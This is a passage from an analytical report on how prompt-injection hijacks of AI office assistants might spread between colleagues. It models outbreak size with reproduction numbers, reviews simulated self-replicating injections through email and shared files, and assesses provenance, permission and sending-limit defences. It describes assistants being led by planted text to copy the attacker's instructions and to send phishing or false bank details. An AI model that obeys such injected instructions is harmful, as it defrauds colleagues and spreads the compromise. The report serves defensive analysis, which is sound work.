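The lack of known outbreaks is somewhat more reassuring than the lack of confirmed single hijackings. One phishing message from Alice's assistant could easily be mistaken for one sent by someone who had stolen her account. A self-replicating injection leaves copies in many mailboxes and files, and the more it spreads, the more likely somebody is to find one, so a large outbreak would be hard to miss. A short chain that died out after two or three assistants might still go unnoticed, especially if each copy looked like the quoted part of a reply.

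## How far could it spread through an organisation?

Whether an attack stops after two or three assistants or keeps going depends mostly on one average. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new compromises that one compromised account or assistant causes. Epidemiologists use the same measure for diseases. For messages sent around an office, R is the product of three quantities:

R = λ × p × T

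Here λ is the number of new recipients the sender reaches per hour, p is the conversion rate, and T is the number of hours until somebody stops the sender. If Alice's hijacked assistant writes to 20 new colleagues an hour for five hours and compromises 1% of them, R is 20 × 0.01 × 5 = 1. Halving any one of the three factors halves R. Matsuoka uses nearly the same product but splits p into the chance that the message arrives, the chance that it works and the chance that the compromise lasts.

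When R is below 1, each round of compromises is on average smaller than the one before, and the spread dies out. One compromise leads to an average of R more, those lead to R², and so on, so the expected total is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R). That is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99, so when R is just below 1, a small change in it greatly changes the expected total.

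When R is above 1, the outbreak tends to grow until it runs short of new victims or somebody intervenes. It can still die out early by chance, because the first few compromised accounts may pass nothing on. If each of many recipients has a small, independent chance of being compromised, an outbreak with an R of 1.5 dies out this way about 42% of the time.

### The baseline from 2018

In the 2018 email data, at least 23 of the 154 hijacked accounts were hijacked through another account in the group, which gives an R of about 0.15. All 23 had sent phishing themselves, because that was the only way Ho and colleagues could recognise a newly hijacked account. As far as anyone can tell, the other 131 accounts each began a separate outbreak, so the expected outbreak is about 1.2 accounts (154 divided by 131), including the starting account.

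The true figure is probably higher, because the study must have missed some successful attacks. Missing a criminal who quietly reads Bob's mail matters less here than it did for the success rate, though, because the attack doesn't spread any further unless Bob's account starts phishing too.

The average also includes 65 accounts whose attackers wrote mostly to outsiders and so had few chances to hijack a colleague's account. If all 23 successes came from the other 89 accounts, R for those accounts would be about 0.26. For even that figure to reach 1, the study would have to have missed about three quarters of the successes. This seems unlikely for accounts that went on to phish, since most attackers wrote to more than 100 people and the study was best at finding mass mailings.

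The median of one new account per 542 colleagues can't be compared directly with R because it leaves out how many people each attacker wrote to. Across all 154 accounts, the conversion rate p was about 1 in 1,800 and the average account reached about 270 colleagues, which again gives an R of 0.15. But 16 of the organisation-wide attackers wrote to more than 1,300 people each. At the same conversion rate, writing to 1,300 colleagues would give an R of about 0.7, so volume alone can bring even generic phishing fairly close to the threshold.

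### How many recipients it takes

R reaches 1 once a sender has reached 1/p new recipients. The rates in earlier sections give very different answers:

| Source of the rate | Rate | New recipients needed for R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing from hijacked accounts, 2018 | 1 in 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Prompt injection against Claude Opus 5, per attempt | about 1 in 740 | 740 |
| Simulated internal phishing at an American university | 5.1% entered data | 20 |
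| AgentWorm, first attempt | about 46% | about 2 |

Only the 2018 rate comes from real compromises that led to further phishing. The university employees entered data on a harmless page, and multi-factor authentication might have stopped a real attacker at that point. The Opus 5 figure comes from a simplified calculation, and an assistant that follows an injection won't necessarily copy it. Even so, the range is more than 800-fold, so a single value of R for "an office" would mean little.

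*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI systems for financial trading, applies similar reasoning to agents. In its model, early spread depends only on how many agents each hijacked agent reaches, multiplied by the chance of hijacking each one. Halving that chance therefore reduces early spread as much as halving the number of agents reached. If 200 assistants all read the same company chat, each hijacked assistant reaches the other 199, so R exceeds 1 once the success rate passes about 0.5%.

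The model's assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful where everyone uses the same assistant. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* also notes that identical agents remove the variation in success rates that would otherwise slow the spread.

### A simulated office

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) comes closest to measuring R among assistants directly. It simulates people who share files but whose assistants never contact one another. An assistant that reads an infected file saves the attacker's instruction in its memory and later writes it into a new file, which a colleague's assistant reads. In the main experiments, an outside service run by the attacker kept the copies of the instruction intact.

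The largest simulations had 30 people and started with three infected files. Assistants infected early each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. This average (R) fell below 1 as fewer uninfected assistants remained. The attack reached 60–80% of assistants running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant of the four models, and 90–100% of those running on the two least resistant.

R was above 1 partly because the experimenters had arranged the file sharing so that outbreaks would neither die out nor trivially reach everyone. There was also no security team to intervene. The attack was weaker without the outside service. In a separate test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it infected at least one assistant in 38% of runs but reached a third assistant in the chain in only 12%. Most of the planted instructions were also fairly harmless, such as a preference for a brand of drink. When the experimenters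 used dangerous instructions instead, the share of GPT-5.6 Luna runs that reached a fourth assistant in the chain fell from 24% to 8%.

How the infection grew is probably more informative than the value of R. It reached about one more assistant every two time steps instead of doubling, because assistants didn't come across infected files often enough. In the study's smaller simulations, an assistant that read an infected file adopted the instruction 69–100% of the time, depending on the model. But only 18–55% of the files that clean assistants read were infected, so how often people shared files limited the spread more than the assistants' resistance did.

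In the same experiment, one infected file kept infecting new readers for 41 of the 60 time steps and caused 22 of that run's 30 infections, directly or through its readers. Repairing the assistant that wrote the file would not have stopped this. So T, the time until containment, may end for an email to Bob when somebody disconnects Alice's assistant, but for a shared document it ends only when somebody finds the document.

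### A projection for 40,000 agents

Zhang and colleagues used their laboratory success rates to project how AgentWorm would spread across 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They assumed that each infected agent contacts five others per round, and that cleaned agents can be reinfected. A round has no fixed length in hours. If operators clean up 5% of infected agents per round, the infected share settles at 95–97% of all agents, depending on which model the agents run on. If they clean up 50%, it settles at 37–58%.

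The paper's graphs label each curve with a reproduction number, from 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5 to 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5. Each number is the five contacts multiplied by the success rate, so it counts new infections per cycle. R as defined in this report counts new infections over the whole time an agent stays infected, which is about 20 cycles if operators clean up 5% of infected agents each cycle. Lifetime figures from the same epidemic model are 21 to 32 with 5% cleanup and roughly 1.6 to 2.4 with 50%.

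The infected shares follow from these lifetime figures. If a share *i* of the agents is already infected, only a share 1 − *i* of contacts can produce a new infection. The outbreak levels off when R × (1 − *i*) = 1, or *i* = 1 − 1/R. An R of 21 gives 95%, and an R of 1.6 gives about 37%.

The laboratory success rates are probably too high for a real office, but lower rates wouldn't necessarily prevent an outbreak. With a success rate of only 2% and a cleanup rate of 5%, the same equations still leave nearly half the agents infected, because each infected agent has many cycles to infect others. With a cleanup rate of 50%, the infection dies out if the success rate is below 20%. The speed of cleanup therefore matters at least as much as the success rate, but Zhang and colleagues assumed both cleanup rates rather than measuring them.

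In the equations, an agent that has ignored the injection ten times is also as likely as ever to obey it the next time. That is hard to believe, because this kind of software tends to respond to the same text in much the same way. Cleaned agents in the equations are as vulnerable as before, although a company that had found the injection would presumably try to block it.

Another assumption is uniform mixing, meaning that any agent is equally likely to contact any other. In *Modeling and Simulation Study of the Propagation and Defense of Internet Email Worm*, Zou, Towsley and Gong use a simple grid to show how a similar assumption exaggerates the speed of email worms. Suppose each person on the grid has links to four neighbours, and one infected person infects three of them. If the four infected people were scattered across the grid, they would have 16 links to uninfected people. Because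 they are next to each other, they have only ten, so a model that ignores the clustering overestimates the speed by 60% at that point. Zou and colleagues also found overestimates on all three kinds of network they simulated, each with 100,000 users. Offices are clustered in the same way, since Alice's closest colleagues mostly write to one another.

The projection also assumes that every agent runs with default settings. That may be fair for OpenClaw, given how few of the published configurations used the controls that worked, but it is less plausible for a company whose IT department sets permissions centrally. Thousands of unrelated installations also don't form a single network the way a company's email does. At one contact per cycle and 50% cleanup, the infection dies out even in this model. The projection gives good reason to think that occasional cleanup can't keep up with an infection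 that agents keep passing on, but it is little help in estimating how many of one company's assistants would be infected.

### People and assistants together

A compromise in Alice's office can spread between people and assistants. A hijacked assistant can phish for Bob's password, and a criminal who has the password can then give instructions to Bob's assistant. Separate values of R for people and for assistants would not include this spread.

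Matsuoka illustrates the problem with two classes of agent. Networked agents can send messages and write to shared files, while more isolated agents read some of what the networked ones produce. The table gives the number of new compromises that each compromised agent causes, with the values after added controls in brackets:

| Compromised agent | New networked agents | New isolated agents |
|---|---|---|
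| Networked | 0.75 (0.35) | 0.40 (0.08) |
| Isolated | 0.55 (0.10) | 0.45 (0.12) |

The spread would die out among networked agents alone, where R is 0.75, or among isolated agents alone, where R is 0.45. But it grows when the two classes can compromise each other. One compromised networked agent leads on average to four in its own class, counting itself, because 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4. Those four compromise 1.6 isolated agents, and further spread among isolated agents brings their total to about 2.9. Those 2.9 then compromise 1.6 networked agents, which is more than the one that started the cycle.

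The combined R, which is the largest eigenvalue of the table, is 1.092. It is smaller than 1.6 because it measures growth per round of compromises, and a full trip between the classes takes several rounds. Message isolation, quarantine of imported files, locked startup instructions and faster removal reduce it to 0.381. Some routes can stay open as long as these controls weaken the loop enough to keep R below 1.

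Matsuoka makes clear that all eight values are invented, so 1.092 is not an estimate for any real system. The general test is more useful. When R within each class is below 1, the combined R is above 1 if the product of the two crossing numbers is greater than the product of the amounts by which the two within-class R values fall below 1. In the example, the product of the crossing numbers is 0.40 × 0.55, or 0.22, and the product of the shortfalls is 0.25 × 0.55, or about 0.14.

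We can apply the test to an office by treating employees' accounts as one class and their assistants as the other. The 2018 data suggest that each compromised account leads to about 0.15 more compromised accounts on average. Suppose each hijacked assistant leads to 0.5 more hijacked assistants. A mixed outbreak would then grow if the product of the crossing numbers exceeded 0.85 × 0.5, or about 0.43. For example, it would grow if each compromised account led to 0.7 hijacked assistants and each hijacked assistant led to 0.7 compromised accounts, which gives a product of 0.49.

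Nobody has measured either crossing in a real office. Matsuoka proposes using a contained test system to measure contact, success and removal time separately for each pair of classes. Until someone does this, a company that sends its staff simulated phishing and separately tests its assistants with injections could do well on both tests and still be vulnerable to an attack that combines the two.

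### Who writes to whom

So far λ has been an average, but some employees write to far more people than others. *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses* (Newman, Forrest and Balthrop, 2002) examines how much this matters. Email viruses of the time often sent themselves to everyone in a victim's address book, so the researchers used address books to reconstruct the network among 16,881 active users at a large university. Even in the worst case, where every recipient catches the virus and passes it on, an outbreak could reach only about 54% of the users, because many had no link to anyone else or weren't in any infected user's address book.

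Protecting users at random barely reduced the largest possible outbreak, while protecting the roughly 10% with the biggest address books almost eliminated it. People with big address books also tended to appear in many other people's, so they were especially likely to receive a virus as well as best placed to pass it on.

Differences in how many contacts people have can push R above 1 even when the average number of contacts suggests it is lower. In a company where 900 people have 10 contacts each and 100 people have 100 each, and all contacts go both ways, the average is 19 contacts. At a conversion rate of 3%, that suggests an R of about 0.6. However, more than half of all links lead to one of the well-connected people, so someone reached through a randomly chosen link has about 57 contacts on average, which brings R to about 1.7.

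Distribution lists make the imbalance worse. Zou and colleagues point out that the university study omitted them, although a single list address can connect an ordinary user to thousands of people. They examined more than 800,000 Yahoo email groups and found sizes from 4 to more than 100,000. R depends on how many people receive a message, however few addresses the sender enters. At the overall conversion rate from 2018, one email from Alice's assistant to a list of 2,000 colleagues would give an R of about 1.1, even if Alice had few contacts of her own.

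*Scale-free topology of e-mail networks* gives some support to focusing protection on a few well-connected people. In networks dominated by a few heavily connected addresses, the threshold for lasting spread is much lower or even disappears, but those addresses are also obvious targets for monitoring.

Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues followed up the university study in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses*, with less encouraging results. They compared the address-book network with one based on emails people actually exchanged over four months in a large corporate department. Stopping an epidemic would mean protecting about 10% of users in the address-book network and about 87% in the email network. They thought even 10% was probably too many to be practical, and argued for slowing down senders instead. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a single department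 is likely to be more tightly connected than a whole university. But an assistant that can search Alice's mailbox can find everyone she has corresponded with, whether or not she saved their addresses, so the email network is probably the better guide to how far a hijack could spread.

The well-connected people may also be hard to identify in advance. In Alice's company, the assistant whose files are most widely read might belong to whoever keeps the holiday calendar. In the large file-sharing simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Each of the three biggest spreaders was the assistant whose files the most others had read in its run.

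## What can proof of a message's origin establish?

Each colleague who receives a message from Alice's assistant has to decide how far to trust it. Provenance, a checkable record of how a message was produced, could help them. It might show which account sent the message, whether a person or an assistant wrote it, who authorised it, and which outside content influenced it. Companies can already establish the sending account fairly reliably. The other details are harder to establish and matter more when somebody has hijacked an assistant.

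Suppose Bob receives a message from Alice's account that gives new bank details for a supplier. At least five different events could lie behind it:

| What happened | Who wrote it | Who authorised it | Outside content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice typed it from company records | Alice | Alice | None |
| Alice asked her assistant to write it from company records | Assistant | Alice | None |
| Alice asked her assistant to pass on the supplier's email | Assistant | Alice | The supplier's email |
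| An outsider's email hijacked Alice's assistant | Assistant | Nobody at the company | The outsider's email |
| A criminal logged in as Alice | The criminal | Nobody at the company | None needed |

SPF, DKIM and DMARC give the same result in all five cases. If Bob also knew that an assistant had written the message, he could rule out Alice and the criminal as writers, but he still couldn't tell an honest assistant from a hijacked one. Knowing that outside content was involved wouldn't be enough either, because Alice might have asked her assistant to forward that content.

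Authorisation separates the harmful cases from the others, but it is difficult to record. Alice probably gave her assistant permission to send email when she set it up months ago. A log showing that she allowed it to write to colleagues would be accurate for both the honest message and the hijacked one. Even proof that Alice wanted this particular message sent wouldn't show that the bank details were correct, since a criminal might have broken into the supplier's mailbox.

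### Showing that an assistant sent it

Email has long had a "From" field for a message's author and a separate "Sender" field that can name whoever sent it for them, such as a secretary. Some mail programs show such a message as one person writing "on behalf of" another. An AI assistant could be named in the "Sender" field, but DMARC checks only the "From" address, and the "Sender" field is only as reliable as the software that fills it in.

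When an assistant works through Alice's account, Bob may see no sign that the assistant sent the message. Microsoft says this arrangement provides strong auditing in some uses, so the company's logs may still identify the agent. That would help an investigator more than it would help Bob, who has to decide what to do before anyone investigates.

An assistant with its own account is easier for Bob to recognise. In Microsoft's system, a company can create many agents from one "blueprint", a template that sets out their permissions. Each agent can have at most one user account, which is permanently linked to it. The company can therefore trace a message from the agent's address to a particular agent and blueprint, but these links don't show which email prompted the agent to write.

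The company can also assign an agent a human sponsor. According to Microsoft, the sponsor of an unpublished agent is often its creator, while sponsors of published agents typically come from the teams that use them. This gives Bob somebody to ask about the agent. But if a whole department uses it, the sponsor may know no more than Bob about why it wrote to him.

Much of this is already in use. Microsoft released Agent 365, its system for managing agents, in May 2026. Support was generally available for agents that act on behalf of users and for agents that work in the background with their own access, but was still in public preview for agents that take part in team workflows with their own access. An agent with a mailbox that colleagues write to probably belongs in this last group, so the arrangement that gives Bob the clearest label was also the least mature.

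Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in the system by mid-November. The figure covers agents of every kind and doesn't show how many can write to a colleague.

Companies can also apply login and access rules to agents much as they do to employees. Microsoft's *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (2026) announced a worldwide release starting in early July. Such rules should help when a thief uses an agent's credentials from an unfamiliar place, but when an assistant is hijacked, there is no unusual login to detect. Microsoft acknowledges this limit in its guidance, which says Agent 365 adds governance around agents but "doesn't control internal behavior".

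### Recording who gave permission

A signed delegation is a digitally signed statement that one party may act for another. It can include limits, such as which files an assistant may read and when its permission expires. The signature lets another system check that the permission is genuine without asking Alice.

In 2020, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published a general method for this called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange. It distinguishes impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, a system that receives the assistant's token cannot tell the assistant apart from Alice. With delegation, the token names Alice as the person represented and the assistant as the one acting.

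The token can also list the programs that handled a job earlier. If Alice's assistant passes a job to a travel agent program, which passes it to a payment program, the payment program's token can name all three. However, the standard requires receiving systems to treat the earlier names only as information and ignore them when deciding what to allow. If an attacker had hijacked the travel program, the token would name that program, but nothing in the standard would make the receiving system more cautious.

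A related IETF standard ties a token to a secret key that its holder keeps, so a thief who copies the token can't use it. This makes account takeover harder but does little against prompt injection, because a hijacked assistant has both the token and the key.

These standards are general and predate today's office assistants, but NIST has begun to address agents specifically. In August, Fisher (2026) argued for a strong identity foundation for agentic AI in *Back to the Future*. Booth (2026) followed in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a NIST series on agent identity, authentication and authorisation. Both are blog posts, so they don't bind companies or software developers.

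*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, also lists agent identity standards among the gaps in the infrastructure that other controls depend on.

Work on the protocols that agents use has had a similar emphasis. MCP (Model Context Protocol) connects agents to tools and data, while A2A (Agent2Agent) lets agents communicate with one another. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed proposed security improvements to both. The MCP proposals concentrated on protecting traffic, cleaning up inputs and verifying identities. The A2A proposals covered data exchange, identity and reducing the risk that somebody manipulates an agent's behaviour. Verifying identities would stop a stranger from posing as Alice's assistant, but it would not stop the attack in our example, because the message really does come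 from her assistant.

### Valid permission for a harmful action

One response is to replace standing permission with permission for each action. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a system in which the agent has no credentials for the resource it needs to change. The agent must submit a proposal that gives the exact action, target and details. Separate software checks the proposal against the company's policy and any supporting evidence, and signs a single-use permission if it passes. A gateway that holds the credentials then compares the agent's request with the permission, records the permission as used, and carries out the action.

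A permission to send email might cover only one message to Bob with a particular text. If a hijacked assistant got permission to send him a harmless note, it couldn't use that permission to send a different message or to write to 500 people.

He and Yu tested the design on computer infrastructure, where the agent's task was to take a machine out of service. They used a simulated target and a script that always made the attacker's request, so their results measure the gateway's behaviour, not how often a model would follow an injection. The gateway blocked requests whose details had changed after approval. It also blocked requests when a tool's output included a false statement that an administrator had approved the action, because nothing the agent read could count as approval.

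In two tests, the software also limited each permission to a single use. In the first, 32 simultaneous requests with the same permission produced one change. In the second, there were 6,560 competing attempts to claim 82 permissions, and exactly one attempt succeeded for each permission.

The most instructive test used a deliberately permissive policy. The agent proposed an undesirable action, the policy allowed it, and the software signed a valid permission. The gateway found that everything matched, so it carried out the action. No part of the system malfunctioned. He and Yu explain that verifying which program is making a request "does not establish trustworthy intent".

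This problem is likely to be worse for email than for infrastructure. A policy can forbid taking a protected database offline because the action and its target are easy to specify. A phishing message does harm through its content, and a note asking Bob to update a supplier's details may look just like a legitimate request. If the policy lets assistants send colleagues routine notes, the phishing message will get a valid signature too.

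The company could require evidence that Alice asked for the message. This would work quite well for a narrow request, such as telling Bob that the meeting has moved to three o'clock, but it would work less well the more freedom she gives her assistant. If she has told it to deal with her inbox, almost any reply could count as something she asked for.

He and Yu also stress that the protection covers only actions that go through the gateway. If Alice's assistant still had a token that let it send mail directly, the attacker could use that instead. Companies would have to find and close all such routes. He and Yu tested only three attempts to bypass the gateway, all on a single computer.

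### When the attacker asks for an agent identity

Agent identities also give criminals something new to ask for. In November 2026 the security company Proofpoint described a technique it calls BluePhishing, in which the attacker persuades somebody to approve an outside agent blueprint instead of giving up a password. Antipov (2026) reports in *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами* that a single approval could let the attacker create up to 250 agent identities in the victim's Microsoft cloud.

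The approval page is Microsoft's own, so an employee who checks the web address will find nothing wrong. The damage depends partly on who approves the request. An administrator can grant access for the whole organisation, whereas an ordinary employee can share only their own access.

Proofpoint demonstrated this only in an experiment, told Microsoft before publishing, and had no evidence that criminals had used it. Its researchers reached information about users and groups, which would help an attacker choose whom to phish but is far less than the ability to send email as an employee. The 250 figure is a limit on how many agents the attacker could create, and many of them could have the same narrow access.

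The case matters for provenance because the new agents would have valid identities. If Bob's company accepted messages from any agent in its directory, it might accept them from one of these. The directory would correctly show that the agent existed and that somebody had approved its blueprint, but not that the person had misunderstood what they were approving.

Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026) explains that Microsoft's agent identities closely resemble its older system for applications and can be abused in many of the same ways. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) had described a related weakness in June. Anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint, the template for a set of agent identities, can get into every identity created from it, including those in other organisations. The shared blueprint makes agents easy to trace, but it also lets an attacker compromise many at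 once.

Proofpoint recommends restricting approval of outside blueprints, checking the permissions they request, and watching the logs for newly created agents. Datadog Security Labs also advises companies to review agents that come from other organisations' blueprints. Reviewing permissions may not be enough, because in Proofpoint's tests, Microsoft's administration tools didn't show the user permissions that agents had inherited from a blueprint.

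In October, Redmond (2026) reported in *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints* that Microsoft planned to let any user create a blueprint by default from early November, without an administrative role. Companies could turn this off, but Redmond considered the default "absolutely not OK". The change wouldn't cause BluePhishing, because creating a blueprint inside the company is different from approving a stranger's. But it would probably leave administrators with many more agents to track, making a malicious one easier to miss.

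### Tracking outside text inside the assistant

None of these identity records shows which outside content influenced a message. The assistant's own account isn't dependable, particularly after an injection, so the software around the model has to track what the model reads.

The simplest approach is to mark the text. *A2AS*, a proposal with contributors from Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Salesforce, puts tags around each piece of text to show whether it came from the user or from a tool. It can also sign inputs so that software can check where they came from and whether anyone has altered them. It gives the model standing instructions to reject malicious inputs and disregard unsafe content.

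The tags are easy to add, but as with the tags in *Prompt Infection*, the model still has to follow them. Neelou and colleagues criticise earlier defences for depending on the model's own reasoning, because protection then varies between models. Yet one of the principles of their own design, *A2AS*, is to use that reasoning, so much of the criticism applies to it too. *A2AS* also includes "behaviour certificates", which limit an agent to approved tools and resources regardless of the model's output. These would be effective against an assistant that tried to run a program, but not against one that sent phishing emails, because Alice's assistant is supposed to send email.

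A stricter approach keeps the outside text away from the model that makes decisions. CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, does this with two models. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to send Bob the delivery date from a supplier's latest email. A "privileged" model receives Alice's request but not the email, and writes a plan to find the email, extract the date and send it to Bob. A "quarantined" model then reads the email. It has no tools, so it can only return the date.

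Ordinary software carries out the plan and records that the date came from the supplier. Before sending anything, it checks whether company policy allows information from that source to be used that way. If the email also contained an instruction to write to everyone in finance, the instruction would have no effect on the plan. The privileged model would never have received it, and the quarantined model could not send a message.

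The attacker can still supply false information. If Alice had asked for the supplier's bank details instead of the delivery date, the quarantined model might return the attacker's account number, and the assistant would send it to Bob as planned. A policy could block payment details that come from outside the company, but it would also block correct details from real suppliers.

This protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. CaMeL's designers reported in 2025 that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the test suite that CAISI used for its early hijacking tests, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. A loss of seven percentage points seems modest for a defence that doesn't rely on the model to recognise an attack. It could easily be larger in an office, because the privileged model has to plan the task before the email is read. If Alice says "handle whatever the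 supplier wants", the model can't write a useful plan in advance.

Neelou and colleagues also object that CaMeL is slower, uses more computing and requires developers to restructure their applications. They were promoting an alternative, so they had some reason to emphasise these drawbacks, but restructuring is a serious obstacle for a company that buys its assistant from somebody else. They describe a similar trade-off for F-secure, which makes the model write a structured plan for inspection before anything happens. The delay starts small and grows with the depth of the plan.

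FIDES, from researchers at Microsoft, gives each piece of information labels for how trustworthy and how confidential it is. The basic rule for trust is simple:

trust(output) = the lowest trust of any input

If Alice's request has a trust of 1 and the supplier's email has a trust of 0, a reply that draws on both has a trust of 0. The software can then refuse a risky action when the decision depends on anything with a trust of 0. This holds however convincing the email is, because its trust depends on where the text came from.

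FIDES can also keep the outside text hidden and let an isolated model answer a restricted question about it, such as whether the supplier has accepted an offer. An attacker might cause a wrong "yes", but couldn't fit an injection into a one-word answer. This is less useful when Alice wants a summary, because a summary has to be free text, which can contain instructions.

CaMeL and FIDES, like Zha and Wang's defence against self-replicating injections, work only within a system whose software applies the labels, and an email to Bob leaves that system.

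### Whether the mark reaches Bob's assistant

When Alice's assistant sends its message, Bob's assistant ordinarily receives the text and the usual email headers, but not the label that identified part of the text as untrusted. Because the message now comes from a colleague, Bob's assistant might trust it more than the outsider's original email. A tag that named only the last agent, as in *Prompt Infection*, would identify Alice's assistant but wouldn't show that the text came from outside.

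One solution would be an extra email header with the name of the assistant, the person it was acting for and the lowest trust level among its inputs. DKIM can already sign selected headers, so the company's mail server could include this one in its signature. Bob's assistant could then check that nobody had changed the header since the email left the server.

The signature wouldn't prove that the record is true. If Alice's assistant filled in the header itself, a hijacked assistant could leave out the outsider's email. The record would have to come from software that monitors everything the assistant reads and sends, and that the assistant cannot alter. He and Yu likewise say that their signed permissions authenticate a statement but don't prove it true.

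Bob's assistant would also have to act on the record. For example, it could refuse to change payment details based on a message with an untrusted source. It could also treat a message with no record as untrusted, so that an attacker couldn't benefit by removing the header.

A company could try this internally without waiting for an international standard. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems where one organisation governs every agent, systems where several organisations agree on shared rules, and open environments with no central authority. Alice and Bob's company is in the easiest position because it can require the same record from all its assistants and block any that don't provide it. If Bob worked for a customer instead, his company would have to decide whether to trust labels from Alice's company, and both companies would need to mean the same thing by "untrusted".

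Proving origin would be harder outside email. An email header is lost when somebody copies a sentence into Teams or a shared document. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the infection spreads through files without any contact between the assistants, so a standard limited to email would miss that route. A person can also retype the attacker's bank details, and software may then be unable to trace where they came from.

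Labelling too many messages as untrusted could be as unhelpful as labelling too few. Suppose each message draws on ten earlier items, and each item independently has a 20% chance of containing something from outside. Only about 11% of messages (0.8¹⁰) would then be free of outside influence. The other 89% would carry the untrusted label and pass it on to later messages. If Bob's assistant refused to act on any of them, it would be nearly useless, so the company would be under pressure to relax the rule.

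Labelling each part of a message with its source could reduce this problem. The record might show that the bank account number came from outside while Alice wrote the rest, so Bob's assistant could treat only the number with caution. Such labelling is feasible when the number is in a separate field, but much harder when a model has blended several sources into one paragraph.

The record could also reveal too much. Bob needs to know that a request depends on outside content, but he doesn't need to know that Alice's assistant had just read an email from her doctor or a recruiter. A standard could limit what he sees to the trust level and the kind of content involved, and keep the full list of sources in a restricted company log.

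## Do sending limits and approvals contain it?

A company that can't reliably tell a hijacked assistant's messages from legitimate ones can still limit how many the assistant sends, or require a person to approve them first. A sending limit caps how many messages the assistant can send, or how many different people it can message, in a given time. It doesn't stop the first phishing message, but it reduces the number of colleagues who receive one before somebody intervenes. Approval is meant to stop the first message too.

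### The virus throttle

The idea of slowing a sender down comes from defences against computer worms. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson observed that an infected computer contacts as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while a healthy one makes fewer connections, mostly to machines it has contacted recently. Williamson therefore proposed limiting only the rate of connections to new machines.

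*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a working version. The software keeps a list of the last five machines contacted and lets connections to them through at once. Other connections join a queue, which releases one destination per second. Ordinary users' queues rarely held more than a handful, so if the queue reaches 100, the software blocks all further connections. The throttle stopped Nimda, a fast worm of the period, in under a second. This fits Balthrop and colleagues' finding that Nimda tried about 400 new machines a second, which would fill the queue in about a quarter of a second.

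False alarms do little harm because the throttle delays connections instead of dropping them, so a legitimate user who trips it usually just waits a moment. The throttle protects other machines but not the one it runs on, so its value depends on how many machines have it. Twycross and Williamson found that worms spread much less when three quarters of machines had it.

Balthrop and colleagues preferred throttling to protecting the best-connected users because it works whatever the shape of the network. But they say the attack's traffic must differ significantly from normal traffic. Nimda's differed by a factor of about 400. If a hijacked assistant writes only to the eight people Alice is meeting today, its traffic may not differ at all. An email throttle that exempted recent contacts would also let the assistant write freely to the colleagues most likely to trust her. Some attackers in 2018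 already seemed to target recent contacts.

### What today's limits allow

Email providers limit sending mainly to keep spammers off their systems. Microsoft's *Exchange Online limits* gives the fixed limits for its business email service, and Google publishes similar ones for Google Workspace. Exchange Online administrators can set tighter limits. Tenable's *2.1.15 (L1) Ensure outbound anti-spam message limits are in place* lists the values recommended in a widely used security benchmark from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), specifically to reduce the harm from business email compromise. According to Augmentt, a software vendor, Microsoft's "Standard" preset uses the same values and its "Strict" preset uses slightly lower ones.

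| Limit per account | Recipients per day | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange Online, fixed | 10,000 | 30 messages per minute |
| Google Workspace | 10,000 in total, 3,000 different people | 2,000 messages per day |
| CIS benchmark and "Standard" preset | 1,000 | 1,000 internal recipients per hour |
| "Strict" preset | 800 | 800 internal recipients per hour |

All of these limits count mail to colleagues, but Microsoft's separate cap on a whole organisation covers only external recipients, according to Microsoft Tech Community.

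The limits appear to cover assistants too. Microsoft's fixed limit applies to applications as well as people. When one account sends from another's mailbox, the message counts against the account doing the sending. An assistant that works through Alice's account would presumably share her allowance, while one with its own mailbox would have a separate limit of 10,000. Google counts messages from people with delegated access towards the user's limit, and it caps messages sent through its programming interface at 500 recipients each.

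These allowances are large compared with past attacks. The average hijacked account in 2018 reached about 660 people inside and outside the organisation, fewer than any daily limit in the table. The attacker in Microsoft's energy-company case sent just over 600 emails. A daily limit of 1,000 would have interrupted the 16 organisation-wide attackers who each wrote to more than 1,300 people, if they had done so within a day. An attacker could also easily reach the fixed limit of 10,000 before anyone can react. Exchange Online lets a company allow up to 1,000 recipients per message, so ten messages would be enough, and an account can send thirty a minute.

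Microsoft also counts a distribution group in the company's shared address book as one recipient, so an email to a group of 2,000 colleagues uses almost none of the allowance. To contain an internal attack, a limit would have to count each member of the group.

Chat messages and shared files don't count towards email limits. *Virus throttling for instant messaging* examined users' real contact lists and found that throttling would greatly reduce the effects of malware that spreads by chat. It also described throttling as relatively easy to do at the messaging server. This would help in Teams, but not with an infected document that colleagues open on their own initiative.

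### How low a cap would have to be

If a compromised account can reach *c* new recipients before somebody checks it, and each recipient is compromised with probability *p*, then R is *c* × *p*. R stays below 1 only if *c* is below 1/*p*.

| Source of the rate | *p* | Largest cap with R below 1 | Expected outbreak at that cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median successful attacker, 2018 | 1/542 | 541 | 542 |
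| Most efficient attacker, 2018 | 1/26 | 25 | 26 |
| Morris II, one configuration | 1/5 | 4 | 5 |
| AgentWorm, all trials | 0.63 | 1 | About 3 |

The two 2018 rates come from real attacks that Ho and colleagues studied, and cover only attackers with a detected success. The overall rate of about 1 in 1,800 would allow a cap of roughly 1,800.

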